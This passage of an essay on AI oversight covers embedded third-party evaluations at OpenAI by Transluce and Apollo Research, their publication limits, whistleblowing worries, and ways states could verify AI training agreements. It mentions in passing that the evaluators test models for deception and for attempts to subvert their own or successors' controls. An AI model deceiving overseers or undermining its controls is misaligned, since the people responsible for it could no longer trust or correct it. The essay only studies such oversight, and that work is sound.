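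In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use at least one model that is available only inside the company, but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, which it already knows least about, though Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

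Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

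If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would then know which employee had a serious complaint, so the programme is a poor substitute for whistleblowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

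Both companies chose their own evaluators and can end the arrangements, since no law requires them. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The most valuable term the evaluators obtained is therefore the right to describe the limits of their reviews. If officials later classified part of the work, they should preserve that right, perhaps by agreeing at the start on unclassified wording for each type of missing evidence.

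### What a rival state would need to see

Even a government that trusts its own laboratories won't trust a rival's. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of certain models, each would need evidence that the other was complying. Without it, the more cautious side would risk falling behind one that cheated. Fist and colleagues recommend faster work on technology that lets "mutually distrustful parties" verify agreements about AI.

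Secrecy about nuclear testing once made it harder for outsiders to judge risk. In September 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission set off an underground explosion, called Rainier, in Nevada. It later stated that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected the blast, which suggested that the Soviet Union could break a test ban unnoticed. The journalist I. F. Stone then learned from government seismologists that a station in Alaska, about 2,300 miles away, had recorded it, and the commission corrected its figure.

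A government can see a rival's data centres in satellite images and roughly estimate their size from the cooling and power equipment. But a data centre that runs chatbots looks much like one that trains a new model, so verifying an agreement about training would require information from inside. Inspectors might check how many chips are running, whether a large training run has taken place, and which tests the resulting model went through.

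Outsiders wouldn't necessarily need the model itself. British and Norwegian researchers have built equipment for a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, where an inspector wants proof that a container holds a warhead but mustn't learn its design. A detector measures the object's radiation behind an "information barrier" and shows the inspector only whether the object passes. The two sides have to inspect the equipment together beforehand, since either might tamper with it. An AI version could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data or algorithm, but engineers would have to show that it could catch a developer who split one large run into several small ones.

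Guide writers can affect whether such an agreement is possible. The invented Larch guide kept the computing budget for each training run Confidential for three years. If every military project did the same, American negotiators would have to get those figures released before they could offer to prove compliance. Chinese officials would probably have the same problem.
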